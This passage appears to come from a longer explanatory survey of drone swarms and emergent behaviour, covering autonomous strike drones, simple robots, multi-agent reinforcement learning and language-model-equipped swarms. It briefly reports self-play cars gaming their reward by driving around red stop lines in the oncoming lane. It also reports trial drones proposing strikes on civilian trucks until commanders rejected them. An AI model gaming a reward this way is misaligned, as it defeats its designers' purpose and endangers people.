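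Auterion, an American drone software company, says that drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a report by the news agency Bloomberg, these drones act autonomously but individually.

### Five drones and one button

The same report, published in August 2026, describes a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. Five small Auterion quadcopters flew in a V formation towards an old tank. An operator used the picture from the lead drone's camera to choose five points on the tank, then pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each heading for its own point, and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges instead of explosives.

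The operator therefore chose the target, the five aim points and the moment of attack. The drones steered themselves and could have followed the tank if it had moved, which takes capable image processing on every drone. But the account mentions no choice that the five made together during the final approach, so five separate drones with the same software could have carried out the same attack. Nothing in the account suggests that another drone would have taken over the aim point of one that dropped out.

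Auterion's own announcements use "swarm" more grandly. In December 2025, the company announced a demonstration with ten drones from different manufacturers, which its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, called "the moment when swarming autonomy stops being a concept". According to the announcement, human operators guided the drones, a "swarm engine" linked them, and their approach was coordinated. The drones therefore probably interacted to some extent, but it is unclear from the announcement who or what coordinated them.

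In January 2026, Auterion reported a live test in Florida in which one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets. The company presented this as the end of the rule that every drone needs its own pilot. That change is valuable for an army short of pilots, but the number of drones one person can direct can grow a great deal without the drones making any decisions as a group.

These groups are still drone swarms in the ordinary sense, but none of Auterion's descriptions shows that they are decentralised, and the Maryland drones had a leader.

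### Mistakes in an unfamiliar place

The Florida test was an early part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme for autonomous drone swarms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes its aim as new tools for finding and destroying targets. InternetUA reports that 27 participants were selected. In the trials, the drones may find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice. A defence official described the commander's role as between making each decision and being left out of it.

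Commanders still give the orders in a separate Pentagon competition for voice-controlled swarms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate their spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

The Swarm Forge trial of June 2026 showed why human confirmation matters. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickup trucks parked outside the permitted area. The commanders rejected the proposals. An official thought the drones had reverted to earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert.

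This was a small test of autonomous intelligence, since the situation differed from the drones' training, and some of them failed it. Flying more drones would probably not have helped, because drones with the same recognition software tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling their results does little to correct them.

Meier told Bloomberg that a human commander currently checks every target before a drone may strike, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without human approval. What these drones decide is therefore limited partly by policy. If people removed that limit, the recognition software inside each drone would make more of the decisions, but the swarm would gain no new ability to reason as a group.

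## Can a swarm do things its designers did not foresee?

The Budapest drones did roughly what their engineers wanted, even when nobody had chosen the details. To find out what else a swarm might do, some researchers have studied much simpler machines, small wheeled robots whose whole program is four numbers.

### Robots with one bit of information

*Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes robots that each have two wheels, no memory and a one-bit sensor that detects whether another robot is directly ahead. The controller sets the speeds of the left and right wheels for each of the two sensor readings, so four numbers define it completely.

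Each robot turns until its sensor detects another robot, then drives straight at it. On a scale from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards), the left wheel turns at −0.7 and the right at 0.3 when the sensor detects nothing, and both turn at 1 when it detects a robot. A group that follows this rule forms an evenly spaced, rotating circle, according to *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023).

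Gauci and colleagues wanted the robots to gather in one place, and tested controllers at regular steps across the whole range of speeds. With the best controller, a robot rotates on the spot when it detects another robot and otherwise reverses along a circle. Neither action takes a robot straight towards another, yet the rule gathered 1,000 robots in simulation and 40 real ones. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, call the algorithm "surprising".

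Even for a rule this short, many successful trials do not guarantee that it always works. Gauci and colleagues proved that the rule brings two moving robots together in finite time, but also that no controller of this kind can guarantee gathering if the sensor's range is too short. Daymude and colleagues then studied deadlock, in which the robots get stuck. Steinberg and Solovey re-examined the problem in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2024) and reached the negative result stated in the title.

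### A search without a target

Testing every controller in turn works when someone can say what the robots should do. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2016), Brown, Turner and colleagues instead asked what behaviours such robots could produce. They used novelty search, an evolutionary search that has no target behaviour and rewards results unlike any found before.

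The search starts with random controllers and runs each one in a simulator. A program reduces the group's motion to five measurements: the robots' average speed, their distance from the group's centre, how much those distances vary, and two measures of how strongly the group rotates. Each behaviour becomes a point in a five-dimensional space, so the program can calculate how far apart any two behaviours are.

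The novelty of a behaviour is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier results:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

If *k* is 2 and the closest earlier results are at distances 1 and 3, the novelty is 2. If another controller later produces the same behaviour, the closest results are at distances 0 and 1, so its novelty is only 0.5. As in the Budapest group's search, the program builds each new generation mainly from high-scoring controllers. The reward for a behaviour therefore shrinks once the search has found it, which pushes the search towards different behaviours.

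The archive ends up with too many results for a person to watch. A clustering program sorts them into groups of similar behaviours and picks a typical example of each, which a person watches and names. Brown and colleagues obtained six classes:

- **Aggregation:** the robots gather in a cluster.
- **Dispersal:** they spread out.
- **Cyclic pursuit:** they form an evenly spaced, rotating circle.
- **Milling:** they rotate around a common centre without forming such a circle.
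- **Wall-following:** they trace the edge of the arena.
- **Random:** they show no recognisable pattern.

The catalogue therefore contains five patterns. Researchers already knew that these robots could perform aggregation and cyclic pursuit, while dispersal, milling and wall-following were new. (Many researchers, including Vega and Nowzari, also call the even circle "milling".) This was a fair success for the method, which found both the known patterns and the new ones without anyone specifying them.

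### Longer catalogues

The five measurements determine what counts as new, so poorly chosen ones can hide a behaviour. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measurements fail to distinguish dispersal from random motion 27% of the time. Three runs of novelty search using them found no dispersal.

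In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) had already tried to avoid this problem. They collected human judgements of which swarms looked alike and trained a neural network to place similar swarms close together. When they also gave each simulated robot a second sensor, they found two new behaviours.

Mattson, Clark and Brown then mixed two types of robot with the same body but different controllers. Nine numbers describe such a swarm: four wheel speeds for each type, and the share of robots of the first type. Even with only 21 possible values for each speed and five for the share, there are about 189 billion combinations, of which each search tried 5,000.

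Across all their experiments, the three researchers counted 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In "snake", a line of robots chases one or more others. In "containment", robots of one type surround others that are moving outwards. In "flail", a line of followers swings around a cluster that keeps bumping into it. Most of the 23 combine two patterns that robots of a single type can produce, and some are just two patterns side by side, such as robots that mill in the middle while others disperse. The count also depends on the researchers' own judgement of which behaviours were interesting and distinct.

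Novelty search contributed less to this total than one might expect. At its best, it returned an average of 8.7 distinct behaviours per run, and random sampling at its best did equally well, though with a different way of measuring and clustering the behaviours. Disorderly swarms can differ greatly in ways that a program measures and a person doesn't care about, so novelty search keeps collecting them. With one general-purpose image network, 72% of the examples that novelty search returned had no pattern, compared with 27% for random sampling.

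The average rose to 16.7 behaviours when a person watched the three most novel swarms in each of 50 generations and kept the interesting ones. But this person saw 150 swarms, whereas the automatic method had returned only 20 examples to label. A person who watched 150 random swarms found about 12 behaviours, so a good part of the improvement came from looking at more swarms.

### Designing a swarm automatically

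In automatic design, an engineer specifies the result and a program searches for a controller that produces it. One method, AutoMoDe, starts with ready-made behaviours and learns when a robot should switch between them. *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Rajbhandari and Sofge, 2023) uses a method with less designed in advance, which evolves the whole neural network that steers the robots, including its connections. Every robot carries a copy of the same network, and the swarm's overall score determines which networks reproduce.

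One task was to spread out over an area. The program divides the arena into squares and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the robots in square *i*. The score is 0 if they are all in one square and highest if they are spread as evenly as possible. For 20 simulated blimps and 16 squares, the maximum is 2.72. The best evolved network averaged 2.53, slightly below the 2.62 of a hand-written rule that moves each blimp away from its nearest neighbours. With ten simulated wheeled robots, evolution did better than the hand-written rule, by 2.09 to 1.87. These robots evolved to spin in circles and reverse whenever another robot was in front of them, which is much like a rule that researchers had already published for one-bit robots.

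The engineers knew in advance what the group would achieve, though not necessarily how. A better example of an unforeseen ability came by accident in earlier work, when blimps of the same kind got over a wall much taller than their set flying height. When blimps collided, one could end up above another, and its height sensor registered the lower blimp as the floor. The upper blimp then rose to its set height above this false floor. A stack of three was tall enough for the top one to cross the wall.

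Rajbhandari and Sofge turned this accident into a task with a 3-metre wall, and scored each network by how many of 20 simulated blimps crossed. They narrowed the sensor's beam because a blimp with a wide beam could detect the wall and climb over alone. With the narrow beam, the blimps had to stack, so they should pass Harwell and Gini's test of outperforming the same number of independent robots. On average, about 17 blimps crossed with evolved networks, compared with 12 to 15 under hand-written rules.

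### What kind of surprise is this?

Very simple rules can produce group behaviour that experienced researchers did not expect, and the blimps' behaviour was also useful. But nearly all the behaviours in the catalogues are spatial patterns. In "snake", each robot only sets its wheel speeds according to one bit, and the person watching interprets this as a chase.

A person also had to notice each behaviour. The blimps crossed a wall before anyone understood how, but they had no way to recognise that this was useful or to apply it to a different obstacle. Crossing became a repeatable skill only after people had worked out the cause and built a score based on it. Novelty search keeps its archive on the computer that runs the search, and one-bit robots have no memory to store a discovery. To progress towards autonomous intelligence, a swarm would have to build on its own discoveries, and none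 of these experiments gave it the means to do so.

Mattson and colleagues expect more interesting behaviour from robots more complicated than these, and from swarms with more than two types of robot. They are probably right, but their results also suggest that novelty search followed by clustering works less well as the number of possible swarms grows and interesting behaviours become rarer. With more capable robots, people may therefore have more behaviours to discover but be less likely to find them.

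### Mapping what one rule can do

Unforeseen behaviour is mostly a risk for anyone who operates a swarm. Simulating a rule under many conditions and mapping the results is one way to reduce that risk. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025) did this for the one-bit rule behind Vega and Nowzari's ring of agents. They varied the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of the sensor's view, and ran ten simulations for each combination.

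The same rule produced six different outcomes, including an even circle, a distorted ellipse, a pile-up after collisions, and a group that broke into pieces. On a map of group size against sensor width, the even circle occurs only in a narrow band, so a single robot that fails to start could change what the whole group does. An engineer can use the map to check whether the remaining robots should still form a circle, without running new simulations. But each map shows only two settings and covers only conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

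### Proving what a swarm will do

Formal verification aims to guarantee that a swarm has a certain property, such as that no two robots ever collide. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the swarm, and a program tries to prove the property for every case the model allows. This is attractive for emergent behaviour because nobody has to foresee the manoeuvre that might lead to a collision.

Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, applied the method to robots that come to flash in unison. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. At 1, the robot flashes and its clock returns to 0, while every other robot multiplies its own clock reading by a number α. If this brings another clock to 1 or more, that clock also returns to 0, and the two robots are in step. With α at 1.3, two robots that start half a cycle apart are in step by the ninth flash,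 although neither robot's rule requires them to flash together.

A simulation follows one set of starting values, whereas the verification program follows whole ranges of values at once by calculating a region that is certain to contain every state the robots could reach. This region may be larger than necessary, so the program may fail to prove some true statements, but any statement it does prove should be true. The drawback is that a range of values may allow several sequences of events, and the program has to follow all of them.

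Schupp and colleagues used a program to show, in under four minutes of computing, that as many as 280 robots synchronise from exact starting values. An ordinary simulation could have found the same result, because the rule involves no chance and an exact start has only one outcome. When each starting value could lie anywhere in a range one hundredth of a cycle wide, the program still succeeded for two robots but failed for three within a minute.

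Some other methods handle larger swarms by leaving out the physics of the robots' movement. Schupp and colleagues object that the physics may cause an unforeseen behaviour. For example, a model of the blimps without collisions and misread heights would have wrongly shown that they could not cross the wall.

### Predicting density instead of individual robots

PhySwarm, the June 2026 system of Jin and colleagues, avoids some of this difficulty by modelling how densely robots occupy each place. For each phase of a task, the density *ρ* changes according to

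∂*ρ*/∂*t* = −∇·(*uρ*) + ∇·(*D*∇*ρ*) + *R*

The first two terms express each robot's velocity rule for the whole group. The *u* term describes how the robots drift, and the *D* term describes how they spread out. The third term, *R*, describes how robots switch between phases. Each phase gains only the robots that others lose, so the total number stays the same.

Engineers can compare the real swarm with the equation's prediction. In the foraging task, the gap between actual and predicted density stayed within bounds, though it widened temporarily when robots changed phase or when the team disabled some of them. The remaining robots kept delivering food, but more slowly. An operator might treat a lasting increase in the gap as a sign that the swarm was doing something the model did not cover, although this would be a new use for the measure.

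The model cannot identify a behaviour outside the phases and influences that people chose, because its equation has no term for one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their density estimates become less reliable for small or widely scattered swarms, and they tested the system only in two dimensions. Ten drones in a large volume of air would be a hard case because the swarm would be small, scattered and moving in three dimensions.

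### When messages get lost

A prediction may also fail because of poor radio communication. In *Simulating the Effect of Degraded Wireless Communications on Emergent Behavior*, Fraser, Hunjet and Szabo (2017) simulated 25 agents that each move away from their nearest neighbour if it is closer than 60 metres and towards it if it is further than 70. With perfect communication, the agents spread out into a regular grid. The team then had the agents send other data on the same radio channel, which crowded out their position messages.

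Light traffic did little harm when the agents sent their positions ten times a second. With heavy traffic and one position message a second, the group covered about 15% less area and the grid became cluttered. The agents discard any position more than two seconds old, so an agent that receives no messages has no neighbour to respond to and stops moving.

With light traffic and one position message a second, the group eventually covered almost the full area but took much longer. An engineer who checked only the final coverage would have missed the delay, which could matter a great deal in a search for survivors.

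### When the simulator is wrong

Mattson and colleagues tested how well behaviours discovered in simulation work on eight real one-bit robots, which cost about $80 each. They first ran novelty search in a plain simulator that included the robots' dimensions and top speeds but not their friction. The search found 18 controllers that produced a recognisable pattern, but only 5 of them worked on the real robots within three attempts.

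The team also built a better simulator. They matched its friction to real collisions and limited the speed to 9 centimetres a second, less than half the robots' maximum, because at higher speeds the robots did not have enough time to sense each other. They also gave the robots bumpers and a more reliable sensor. Of the 30 controllers from this simulator, 27 worked within three attempts.

Milling and wall-following appeared only in the plain simulator and never worked on the real robots. Simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real robots caught on whatever they hit. Of the three new patterns in Brown and colleagues' catalogue, these robots could therefore perform only dispersal. Unexpected behaviour in a simulation may come from the way the simulator works and not carry over to real robots.

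Even a carefully matched simulator can be wrong near the edge of a pattern's range. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) reports that earlier demonstrations of rotating circles on real robots had all taken a lot of trial and error. Vega and colleagues instead measured what their camera-equipped robots could do and picked settings from their maps. Eight robots spread out evenly in every trial of one rule, and six formed a stable circle under another. The simulations predicted that seven would also hold a circle, but the circle that seven real robots formed gradually broke apart.

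## Do drones that train against each other acquire new skills?

The one-bit robots could not keep a discovery or build on it. A drone can do both during training if its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, is a neural network that changes with experience. How much it learns depends partly on its opponents, because a drone that always beats a rival has little left to learn from that rival.

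### How an opponent keeps the task hard

In reinforcement learning, a drone tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. A program then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.998 and there are 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

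A fixed task limits what a drone can learn. Once it flies a course about as fast as its motors allow, more training adds little. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each one's reward also depends on what the others do. When an opponent improves, the same flying earns a drone less reward, so it has to find better tactics, which then makes the task harder for the opponent. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the agents make each other's tasks progressively harder while the reward stays as simple as "win".

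In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *TerraZero* (2026), a study of simulated driving, notes that the surrounding traffic then improves as the driver does, without anyone designing harder situations.

### Hide-and-seek in 2019

The best-known early example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team scored points for touching an object.

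After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away first. Two more stages followed that the researchers had not expected. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

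The agents developed each strategy in response to the previous one, which novelty search could not make its robots do. However, they could ride a box only because the simulator let them push themselves while standing on a box they were holding. Baker and colleagues also thought the game was unlikely to produce a seventh strategy.

The skills carried over poorly to other tasks. The team tested the trained agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and the earlier training helped slightly in three. When the task was to build a shelter, agents that had played millions of games of hide-and-seek learned a little more slowly than agents that started from nothing.

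### A race between two small drones

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, applied the idea to drones that can really fly. Two simulated quadcopters, modelled on a 32-gram version of the Crazyflie, raced through a series of gates. Each learned its own policy from these rewards:

- 10 points for passing a gate while leading, or 5 while behind
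- 50 points for completing a lap in the lead
- small deductions for crashes and for fast rotation

On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 points before deductions, and one that trails throughout earns 30. Drones earn no points for speed, overtaking or blocking. The gate points also guide a losing drone round the course, so the paper's introduction oversimplifies the reward by describing it as only for finishing a lap first.

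Most earlier racing drones learned from a progress reward instead, which pays the drone at every step for getting closer to the next gate:

reward = previous distance to the gate − present distance

The team compared four training set-ups, in which a drone trained either alone or with an opponent and learned from either the progress reward or the sparse reward for gates and laps. Drones that trained with an opponent on the progress reward also received a reward for overtaking. The team used two tracks, a figure-eight and a harder one, each with and without obstacles.

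The drones that had trained alone first flew alone. Each made fifty attempts to complete three laps of each track:

| Track | Success with progress reward | Success with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Harder track | 98% | 94% |
| Harder track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The progress reward failed on both tracks with obstacles because the team had placed the obstacles so that a drone had to move away from the next gate to reach it. Each step away reduces the drone's reward. It would earn this back on the far side, but a drone learning by trial and error seldom gets that far if its first steps are always penalised.

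On open tracks, a lone drone performed better when trained with the progress reward than with the sparse reward. On the figure-eight, it averaged 4.07 metres per second with the progress reward and 3.57 with the sparse reward.

The team then raced the four policies against each other in simulation, with 50 races per pairing on each track. The policy trained against an opponent with the sparse reward won 547 of its 600 races (91.17%). Its most convincing wins were on the open tracks against the policy trained alone with the progress reward, which flew well there. It won all 50 of those races on the figure-eight and 42 of 50 on the harder track.

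The overall average makes the results look better, because in five of the twelve pairings the opponent came from a set-up that failed on that track. Part of the success is also due to the sparse reward, since a lone drone trained with it got round the obstacles on the figure-eight. The clearest evidence that competition helps comes from the harder track with obstacles, where the competitive policy succeeded and neither kind of lone training worked.

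### Blocking, and slowing down when the rival is out

On the harder track, the competitive policy flew at an average of 5.9 metres per second and a top speed of 9.9 against an active opponent. After the opponent crashed, the policy's average fell to 5.3 and its top speed to 8.7. Pasumarti and colleagues call this slower flying risk-averse. The drone could no longer lose the lead, so flying faster would have been more dangerous and earned no extra points.

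In one real race, the drone that was slightly ahead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, where it hit the frame. The team interprets the manoeuvre as blocking, and supports this by showing that the drone took a safer line when its opponent had crashed. One example doesn't establish how often the policy blocks, but the change in line and speed is good evidence that the policy responds to the state of the race.

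### From the simulator to the laboratory

The policies flew on real drones with no further training. On the figure-eight, the average speed of the lone drone trained with the progress reward differed by 0.76 metres per second between simulation and reality. For the competitive policy the difference was 0.43, a reduction the team reports as 44.7%, although the rounded speeds give about 43%. The competitive policy also crashed less and was the only one to complete the real figure-eight with obstacles.

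One possible reason is that an unpredictable rival exposes a drone to more varied situations in training, so real conditions differ less from what the drone has experienced. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave it for later work.

The real-world test was small, with only three races per pairing on the figure-eight. The competitive policy tied for the highest average win rate with the policy trained alone with the progress reward. It won their direct matchup, but drew all three races against the policy trained in a pair with the progress reward, which flew badly and lost to every other opponent. That policy's odd movements were unlike anything in the competitive policy's training, and the competitive drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start.

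The drones also depended heavily on the laboratory. Twenty-five cameras measured both drones' positions, and the policies' commands reached the drones by radio. No sensor detected the obstacles. A policy learned where they were in relation to its drone's position on the track, so it would probably need retraining if someone moved them.

### Four drones and a human champion

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four real drones at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. When they simulated races between four copies of a policy that had trained alone, all four followed the same racing line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

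The team also trained four separate policies together. They learned to avoid each other almost perfectly by taking compatible racing lines. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Each policy had learned to share the track with its three training partners, but not with other drones in general.

A method called league play worked better. One drone learned by racing against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions three quarters of the time and from 20 fixed policies with different habits the rest of the time. Four copies of the resulting policy completed about 90% of the race, but eight copies, twice as many as in training, completed 56%.

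Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion, then raced against these drones. The policy finished all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. The contest was uneven because motion-capture cameras gave the policy every drone's position, whereas Schaepper flew using video from an onboard camera.

Competition seems to have made these drones safer rather than faster. In simulated races between different kinds of policy, those trained alone had the fastest laps and the most first places, but failed to finish most of their races. Those trained through league play were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower. The reward at least partly prompted the safer flying, since it included an adjustable term for proximity to other drones.

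### When one side stops improving

Pursuit and evasion suits this kind of training because one drone's success is the other's failure, but competition alone does not keep making the drones better. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained the latest pursuer against the latest evader. Both developed varied tactics early on, but eventually the pursuer kept the evader in view more than 90% of the time. The evader stopped finding new ways to counter it, which left the pursuer with no pressure to improve.

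Two drones can also go round in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that adapts to its current opponent may forget how to beat an earlier one, which makes the old strategy effective again. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, reduced this problem by keeping old opponents. Over 13 generations, each new policy trained against a growing collection of earlier ones, and met the difficult ones more often. The chance of meeting opponent *j* was

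*p*ⱼ = 0.7/*N* + 0.3 × *c*ⱼ² / (*c*₁² + … + *c*ₙ²)

where *N* is the number of opponents and *c*ⱼ is how often the current policy failed to beat opponent *j*. If there are two opponents, and the policy fails against one half the time and against the other a tenth of the time, it meets the harder one in about 64% of its training.

The team scored each method by the lower of its two win rates, as pursuer and as evader, against policies from the other methods. This method scored 0.59, compared with 0.40 for choosing evenly from the collection and 0.27 for training against only the latest opponent. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the ranking was the same when the team varied the starting positions.

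Both teams flew their policies on real drones, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues report 42 flights. All were one-against-one flights with motion capture and no obstacles. In both studies, the autocurriculum needed people to decide which past opponents to keep and how often to use them.

Drones that work in teams are closer to a swarm. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) flew two drones outdoors in pursuit of a third. Each pursuer carried its own laser scanner and computer and ran a copy of the same policy. The pursuers shared their positions by radio and approached the target from different sides. However, the reward included a term for keeping a chosen distance from teammates, so engineers had designed part of this coordination. Teamwork of this kind doesn't require learned tactics. In *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), robots surround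 a faster robot by following a strategy that people devised and a central planner runs.

### Traffic that learned to merge

The largest experiment of this kind used simulated cars. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 road users share each map. One neural network controls all of them, but each responds to its own surroundings and cannot tell where the others are going. In under ten days of computing, the road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres and gained about 9,500 years of experience.

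The reward depended on reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying signals. The weight on each of these varied at random, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. A driver could not tell which kind it was meeting, so it had to cope with all of them.

In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars into one. Nobody had programmed the cars to merge. Early in training, they left their lanes and crashed. Later they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After about 90 million kilometres of training, every car merged reliably.

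The finished policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. Much of the traffic in them followed other rules, so the policy's skill did not depend on driving among copies of itself. In a simulation where every driver was a copy with cautious settings, a car averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is impressive but weak evidence about real roads, because the simulator supplied nearby cars' positions and speeds directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended the method to policies that learn from simulated camera images.

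*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a smaller attempt at the University of Tartu, which used networks about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and far less experience. On one benchmark its policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Some cars avoided the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving round it in the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

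The same cars learned to give way at junctions, although nothing rewarded them for stopping there. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 cases of a car failing to stop at a stop sign. In 62% of them, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24% it did give way, but before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and caused danger. The penalty for collisions had apparently taught the cars most of what the sign is for, but not the rule that they must stop at it.

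Opponents that learn may not always be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) trained either one car among traffic that did not learn or, in self-play, up to eleven cars that shared a policy. The average results were about the same, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Policies that learn only from each other may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with humans. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a little human driving data to the training.

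### Whose skill is it?

Pasumarti and colleagues trained racing drones in pairs, then kept the policy that had received more reward and discarded the other. The remaining policy could still fly fast laps and race opponents it had not trained with, so the skill shaped by interaction was contained entirely in one drone's policy.

Geles and colleagues trained four racing policies together, and the drones avoided each other almost perfectly. This avoidance depended on how their racing lines fitted together, and it largely disappeared when copies of one policy replaced the other three. The skill belonged to the group and was fragile, which is a serious drawback in a swarm that has to replace lost members.

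Merging is partly an individual skill and partly a collective one. Each simulated car has a general ability to merge, even among unfamiliar traffic, but a merge can happen only when several cars adjust to each other.

### Does this count as swarm emergence?

One answer is no, because emergence in a swarm concerns what the group does through its members' interactions in flight, and a racing drone that learned by competing can still fly a fast lap alone. The training was also centralised. The network that estimated each drone's prospects during training received the full state of both drones, and a program adjusted the policies from outside, much as the Budapest group's evolutionary search tuned its flock before take-off.

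One can also answer yes, because no engineer programmed blocking into the drones or merging into the cars. Both behaviours arose from interaction. They also pass the interaction test after training, since a drone can block only a rival that is present, and the cars merge without a central planner.

The disagreement mostly disappears when each behaviour is considered separately. The merge is emergent while it happens, but the fast solo lap is not, even though the drone learned it partly through interaction. The solo lap is more relevant to the hope that groups will lead to autonomous intelligence, because the drone keeps the ability when it leaves the group. However, it gives little reason to fly a swarm, since the drone learned by training against a rival that existed only in a simulator.

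All the teams that flew real drones also used policies trained in simulation, with no further training on the hardware. When the racing drone met an opponent that flew strangely, it crashed in all three races, and it could not learn from the crashes between races.

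## Would drones that carry language models make a more intelligent swarm?

Language models are the most common kind of foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data such as text and images. A foundation model's general knowledge might let a drone handle unexpected events better than the racing drones' fixed policies do. If every drone in a swarm carried such a model, the swarm might respond sensibly to an event that nobody had programmed it for, but it would then be harder to tell whether the intelligence came from the swarm or from the models.

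### Designers and operators

*How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes two roles for a language model. As a designer, it writes the controller, the program that a robot then runs. As an operator, it receives the robot's sensor readings and messages and outputs an action, such as a command to go to certain coordinates.

The two roles can work together. In one example, a robot photographs a loose bolt. The operator model identifies the problem and calls a function for handling the bolt, but the robot has no such function. The designer model writes one and sends it to the rest of the swarm, and the operator model tries again.

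A designer model can also write code before the mission, when people still have time to test it. Code written during a mission can respond to new events, but nobody can check it first. As a compromise, Strobel and colleagues suggest that the model could adjust a few settings in a controller that people have already tested.

In the designer role, a model faces an old difficulty in swarm engineering, because people want a certain group behaviour but can program only the individual robots. Foundation models typically have no training in how individual behaviour leads to group behaviour. The proposed remedy is to check the code for errors, then check that it produces the right group behaviour, and then look for security flaws. The second check is the hardest. In an early test in 2024, the same researchers gave GPT-4o a video of simulated robots moving at random, and it wrongly identified the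 motion as flocking. Newer models may do better.

### What LLM2Swarm has demonstrated

The 2026 article is a viewpoint with no new experiment. The demonstrations come from *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024), which presents software that connects language models to simulated Pi-pucks (small wheeled robots). The paper does not give the number of robots, though one message refers to Robots 1, 2 and 3. Each robot had its own connection to GPT-4o, which ran on outside servers.

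In the designer role, the model wrote a working controller that made the robots gather in the centre of an arena and then disperse. In the operator role, the robots wandered over a field and exchanged messages about whether it contained more crops or more weeds. The researchers then disabled the robots' wheels, made one robot detect only weeds, and placed an injured person in the field. The models identified all three problems in their messages, although the prompt described none of them.

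This is more flexible than anything the one-bit robots could do, but the test was easy. The prompt included an instruction to discuss anything unusual, and the simulated sensor reported the words "injured person", so no model had to recognise a person in a camera image. Strobel and colleagues present these as proofs of concept and leave systematic performance measurements to later work.

### New code for a stuck swarm

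In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) tested a language model as the designer during a mission. Their robots had to move forward in a square formation and had no code for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, one robot sent the positions of the robots and obstacles to an outside language model, DeepSeek R1, and asked it to improve the code. The robot then passed the new program to its neighbours, which spread it through the group.

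The team demonstrated this once with six real robots, four on the ground and two in the air, tethered to the ceiling. In simulation, 34 robots completed the mission in 17 of 20 trials. In the other three, the new code no longer included the mechanism for detecting stuck robots, and the group left some robots behind.

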